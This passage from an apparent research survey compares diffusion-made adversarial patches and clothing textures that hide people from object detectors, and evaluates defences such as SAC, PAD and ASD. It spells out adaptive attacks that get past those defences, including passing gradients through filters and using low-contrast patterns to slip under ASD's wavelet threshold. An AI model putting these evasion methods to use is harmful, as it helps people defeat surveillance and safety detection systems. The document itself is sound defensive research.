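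Wang and colleagues replaced the survey with the CLIP similarity between the finished patch and GPT-4o's description of the source picture. This measures whether a dog in the patch still resembles the described dog. A distorted but recognisable dog could therefore score well even if people would not find the shirt ordinary.

None of these tests measures whether a passer-by would notice the print. To test this, researchers could show participants a mix of photographs of adversarial and ordinary shirts, give them an unrelated task, and ask afterwards whether anything looked odd. Asking people directly how natural a picture looks makes them examine it more closely than they would a shirt in the street.

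### How recent the detectors are

Many studies still use detectors from 2015 to 2020, such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. These make results easier to compare with older work but provide little evidence about newer systems. Among the diffusion-based methods, UV-Attack and the image-editing camouflage by Fang's group were tested on YOLOv8, and VFACamou on YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. BadPatch has the most recent selection, with the small versions of YOLOv10 and YOLOv12 and the transformer-based RT-DETR.

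The next table shows attack success rates from Wang and colleagues' pasting test, with YOLOv3 for comparison. The third row is the average for the ten BadPatch patches made for other detectors.

| Patch | YOLOv3 | YOLOv10s | YOLOv12s | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source picture, not optimised | 29.7% | 16.0% | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| BadPatch, made for this detector | 70.4% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
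| BadPatch, made for other detectors | 43.0% | 31.4% | 25.1% | 45.4% |
| T-SEA, made for YOLOv4-tiny | 39.0% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 32.1% |

Newer detectors are still vulnerable when the attacker has their gradients. Patches made for other detectors are less effective, but newer detectors do not consistently resist them better than older ones do. Compared with the source picture, these transferred patches add about 13 percentage points on YOLOv3, 15 on YOLOv10s, 8 on YOLOv12s and 18 on RT-DETR. T-SEA, made for a detector from 2020, is almost as strong on YOLOv10s and YOLOv12s as the BadPatch patches made for those two detectors.

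These results come from tests on screen. In print, the four methods compared above were tested on detectors no newer than YOLOv8, and none of the four studies covers YOLO26 or YOLO27. Zhu's clothing test includes YOLOv11 and Liu's vehicle test includes DINO, but neither pattern was made with a diffusion model.

The four studies also do not include an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a written prompt describes instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. A print that lowers the score for "person" might not hide its wearer from such a model, because the operator could also search for "shoes" or "someone carrying a bag". But the print might defeat those searches too if they depend on similar visual features.

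People wearing a print often do not know which detector a camera uses. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes how a YOLO detector stopped marking him as a person when he held up a shirt by the artist Simon Weckert. Weckert had developed its pattern by repeatedly altering random patterns and checking the detector's confidence. The demonstration shows that the shirt can work on the detector Weckert used, but Weckert says he cannot claim that it works on Berlin's police cameras, because the police have not disclosed their software.

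## Defences and how diffusion-made textures fare against them

The software behind a camera may also include a defence against adversarial prints. Most defences find and erase the pattern, filter the image or the detector's internal values to weaken the pattern, or train the detector on attacked images.

### Erasing, filtering and training

Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a segmentation network to mark the pixels of adversarial patches. It extends the marked area to a complete shape and removes it before the detector processes the image. NAPGuard instead trains a network to draw a box around the patch. Jedi marks areas with high entropy, where pixel values are hard to predict, and paints over them.

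Filters change the image or the detector's calculations more gradually. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) weakens areas where neighbouring pixels differ strongly. Feature norm clipping (FNC) limits the detector's internal values, which tend to be unusually large where there is a patch.

*DisPatch* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) filters the image with a diffusion model. It hides half of the image behind a checkerboard mask, and the model fills in the hidden squares from the visible ones. A second pass does the same for the other half, which gives a complete new image. *DisPatch* then sorts the pixels into two groups by how much they changed and replaces the group that changed more.

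This method relies on the diffusion model changing adversarial areas more than ordinary ones. The difference may be smaller for a patch made by a diffusion model, since it already resembles the images these models produce. But even if the method replaces the patch with something that looks similar, the replacement might lack the details that fool the detector.

Adversarial training changes the detector itself:

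$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training image, $y$ its correct boxes and $\theta$ the detector's weights. For each image, the program searches for the change $\delta$, within a set limit, that causes the largest detection error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Most versions allow only faint noise over the whole image, for example changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels.

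*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds small patches to this faint noise. It places a patch at a random position inside the box around each person or object, divides it into smaller squares, and keeps the half of the squares with the largest gradients. Doubling the patch size made the detector much less robust, so PBCAT covers the rest of the image with the faint noise. Faster R-CNN trained this way had an AP of 60.2 against AdvTexture (2022) and 56.4 against AdvCaT (2023), two clothing attacks that don't use diffusion models.

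Those scores come from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises the pattern against it. The attacker usually backpropagates through the defence. If a step in the defence has no useful gradient, the attacker can still run it as normal but calculate the gradient as if it left the image unchanged. The loss can also penalise patterns that the defence would detect. A non-adaptive test measures only how well a defence works against attackers who did not expect it.

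### Diffusion patches and patch finders

In 2023, Lin and colleagues tested SAC on YOLOv2 with three patches. SAC raised mAP from 2.68 to 24.53 for the noise-like patch by Thys and colleagues and from 12.06 to 16.32 for the GAN patch. For the diffusion patch by Lin and colleagues, mAP was 11.62 with and without SAC, which suggests that SAC rarely detected it.

They suggest that SAC failed because its network was trained on noise-like patches and could not recognise other kinds. Their experiment does not test this explanation, and it covers only one detector and one defence. Even with SAC, YOLOv2 performed poorly against the noise-like patch.

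In a later benchmark, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences against 13 patch attacks, including the diffusion method by Lin's group. The table shows the AP for detecting people with four of the defences, where a higher AP means a better defence.

| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
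| Noise-like (Thys and colleagues) | 33.89 | 52.37 | 74.36 | 72.32 | 68.36 |
| GAN (Hu's group) | 73.48 | 73.47 | 81.26 | 80.50 | 83.15 |
| Diffusion (Lin's group) | 71.23 | 71.42 | 74.01 | 81.32 | 84.59 |

SAC again gave almost no protection against the diffusion patches. The area it marked overlapped them by only 1.3% (IoU), compared with 20.9% for the noise-like patches. NAPGuard, which was designed for natural-looking patches, raised AP by less than three points.

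PAD and NutNet helped more. PAD compares the information content and compressibility of image regions, and NutNet rejects image blocks that do not resemble ordinary image data, so both depend less on earlier examples of similar patches. However, PAD takes about 30 seconds per image. DIFFender, a defence based on a diffusion model, raised AP by less than one point.

The diffusion patches were also weak attacks in this benchmark. The detectors had an AP of 71.23 against them without a defence, so a defence had less accuracy to recover. With SAC, the detectors performed better against the diffusion patches (71.42) than against the noise-like ones (52.37). Evading a patch finder therefore does not by itself make a patch more dangerous. In the 2023 test, however, the diffusion patch was a strong attack, and with SAC in use it was the most effective of the three.

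Zheng and colleagues also tested the common explanation that natural-looking patches evade defences because they contain less fine detail, and found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and noise-like patches. Their own explanation, which is close to that of Lin's group, is that natural-looking patches differ statistically from the patches used to train the defences.

To check this, they retrained three defences on a dataset with 94 types of patch. Against the diffusion patches, AP rose from 68.50 to 76.48 with SAC and from 71.37 to 85.71 with NAPGuard. This supports the explanation, but the training data included patches from the same diffusion method, so the networks may have learned to recognise those patches. Against two attacks held back from the training data, AP with SAC rose from 4.17 to 71.29 and from 34.27 to 64.47, but both attacks make noise-like patches.

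A stricter test would train one copy of SAC on additional noise-like patches and another on the same number of diffusion patches, then evaluate both on diffusion patches with new subjects, preferably from a different generator. If only the second copy improved, the improvement would be due to the type of training patch rather than the amount of data. The test should also include ordinary picture T-shirts, because a network trained to find adversarial patches that look like dogs might mark every printed dog.

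Retraining alone would not protect against an attacker who knows about SAC. In the benchmark's adaptive attacks, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD remained fairly effective. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes the gradient hard for an attacker to use. This weakens the evidence that PAD is robust, since a better attack method might overcome the problem.

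### One set of clothes against nine defences

The benchmark covers patches but leaves printed clothes and cars to future work. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine defences on patterns that cover a shirt and trousers. Most were designed for patches, so the group first checked whether patch size matters. With a normal-sized patch, FNC kept Faster R-CNN's AP above 53, compared with 37.30 without a defence. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide and high and the attack was adaptive, FNC no longer made a significant difference.

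The clothing texture was optimised pixel by pixel using the 3D rendering method from AdvCaT, with no attempt to make it look natural, so the results do not apply directly to diffusion-made prints. In simulation, the texture lowered the AP of the undefended Faster R-CNN to 0.03, while a random texture left it at 88.52.

Adversarial training worked well against this texture, keeping AP at 62.65. When the group optimised a new texture against the adversarially trained detector, AP fell to 5.97. That texture was less effective against some of the other defences, so the group optimised another against three models together: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC. This last texture lowered AP to 17.24 or less with every defence, including seven that the group had not used in the optimisation.

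They then printed the textures on cloth and filmed two people turning in circles. The table shows attack success rates on Faster R-CNN at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| Defence | Clothes made for the undefended detector | Clothes made for the adversarially trained detector | Clothes made for all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
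| IDBD (entropy and pixel differences) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |

Adversarial training almost completely stopped clothes made for the undefended detector, but clothes made for the adversarially trained detector still succeeded in about three quarters of cases. Clothes made for all three models succeeded in at least 64.84% of cases against every defence. Success rates with SAC and NAPGuard were exactly the same as without a defence, so these two defences apparently detected nothing to erase on the printed clothes.

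The physical sample is small. It included only two people, both between 178 and 188 centimetres tall, and the percentages are all consistent with a total of 128 frames. Most defences worked better when the wearer stood sideways and less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the clothes made for all three models succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

The adversarially trained detector had learned only from faint noise, not from patches as in PBCAT. PBCAT had much higher AP under adaptive attacks, but these used AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which restrict the pattern more than free pixel optimisation does. The clothing study did not include PBCAT, so it does not show whether training with patches would have helped.

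### Spectral decomposition

In April 2026, several researchers from the same laboratory published Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), which is meant to work against both patches and full textures (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*). ASD blurs areas with unusually strong contrast and then uses an adversarially trained detector.

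To measure contrast, ASD applies a wavelet transform, which separates an image into details of different sizes while keeping track of their location. In the Haar version used here, each block of two by two pixels with brightness values $a, b$ (top row) and $c, d$ (bottom row) gives three differences and one overall value:

$$D^h = \tfrac{1}{2}(b+d-a-c), \quad D^v = \tfrac{1}{2}(c+d-a-b), \quad D^d = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+d-b-c), \quad A = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d)$$

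The complete procedure is as follows:

1. The program converts the image to greyscale and calculates these four values for every block.
2. It repeats the calculation on the overall values $A$, so that each new level captures details twice as large. The default is three levels.
3. At each level, it combines the three differences into one strength, $\sqrt{(D^h)^2+(D^v)^2+(D^d)^2}$, and averages this over neighbouring blocks. It marks areas where the average exceeds a threshold of 0.17 at the first level, 0.34 at the second and 0.68 at the third.
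4. It blurs every area marked at any level and passes the image to the detector.
5. It runs the detector on four versions of the image, using zero, one, two and three levels, and merges the resulting boxes. Small and distant people need fewer levels, because otherwise the program may blur the whole person.

If a shirt has vertical stripes one pixel wide, with brightness values of 0.2 and 0.8, $D^h$ is 0.6 and the other two differences are zero. The strength is therefore well above 0.17, and the program blurs the shirt. If the brightness values are 0.50 and 0.55, the strength is 0.05 and the program leaves the shirt unchanged.

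An attacker can therefore try to evade the filter with a low-contrast pattern, which adversarial training is meant to stop. The next table shows Faster R-CNN's AP under adaptive attack. "AdvTshirt" is the 2019 attack that warps the patch to imitate creases.

| Attack | No defence | ASD alone | Adversarial training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Thys and colleagues) | 36.99 | 58.78 | 55.46 | 88.00 |
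| AdvTshirt | 8.93 | 60.16 | 9.59 | 62.04 |
| AdvTexture | 0.21 | 15.86 | 29.08 | 70.08 |
| AdvCaT | 0.32 | 4.71 | 39.59 | 54.64 |

ASD and adversarial training work much better together against the patch and AdvTexture. For the patch, Zhang and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks: passing the gradient through the filter, penalising strong wavelet values, and limiting brightness to between 0.415 and 0.585. Limiting brightness was the most effective against ASD alone, but with adversarial training added, AP stayed at 88.00 or higher against all three.

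Their argument for why the combination works assumes that small wavelet values always mean small changes to the pixels, which isn't true. They prove only that small pixel changes give small wavelet values. Darkening a whole shirt evenly changes the pixels a lot, yet the wavelet differences inside the shirt remain zero. A pattern of large, smooth colour areas might therefore evade both parts. The defence had its lowest AP against AdvCaT, whose limited set of camouflage colours keeps the contrast low.

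On Faster R-CNN, ASD with adversarial training averaged 68.69 over the four attacks, 21.73 points above the best older defence in the comparison. The older defences also used the adversarially trained detector. The comparison did not include PBCAT, whose published scores are about ten points lower than ASD's for AdvTexture and slightly higher for AdvCaT, though the two tests may differ in their details.

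ASD's lead on YOLOv8 was smaller. It averaged 57.81, which is 4.67 points above the best older defence, LGS with adversarial training (53.14). The 10.15-point lead given in the paper is over adversarial training alone. The full version of ASD makes detection about 2.5 times slower.

The physical test used existing videos of people in AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes made for the undefended detector. ASD with adversarial training reached an AP of 100 against both, but adversarial training alone reached 99.01 and 100. The test therefore gives little evidence of what the filter adds, and none of how it handles clothes made to defeat it. In the 2025 clothing study, adversarial training also stopped attacks from clothes made for the undefended detector.

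### What might happen with diffusion-made textures

The GAN patches from 2021 are the closest thing to a diffusion-made print that ASD has been tested on. With ASD, AP was between 89.62 and 92.67, but the patches were not adapted to the defence, and the paper gives no scores for them without it. ASD may have an advantage over SAC because it does not need to distinguish an adversarial picture of a dog from an ordinary one. It blurs any print that has enough contrast, and blurring an ordinary T-shirt rarely prevents a detector from recognising the person wearing it.

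There seems to be no published test of a defence on diffusion-made textures that cover a whole garment or vehicle. No defence seems to have been trained on AdvT-shirt-1K either. Wang and colleagues released this set of photographs of T-shirts with diffusion-made textures partly for developing patch finders.

An adaptive diffusion attack should be possible, because the gradient can pass through many defences to the generator just as it passes through the detector. However, diffusion attacks may weaken more than pixel attacks when they must fool several models. In the clothing study's simulation, optimising pixels against three models instead of one raised the undefended detector's AP only from 0.03 to 0.19. The diffusion patch that Lin and colleagues optimised against nine detectors lost more strength, especially on YOLOv4.
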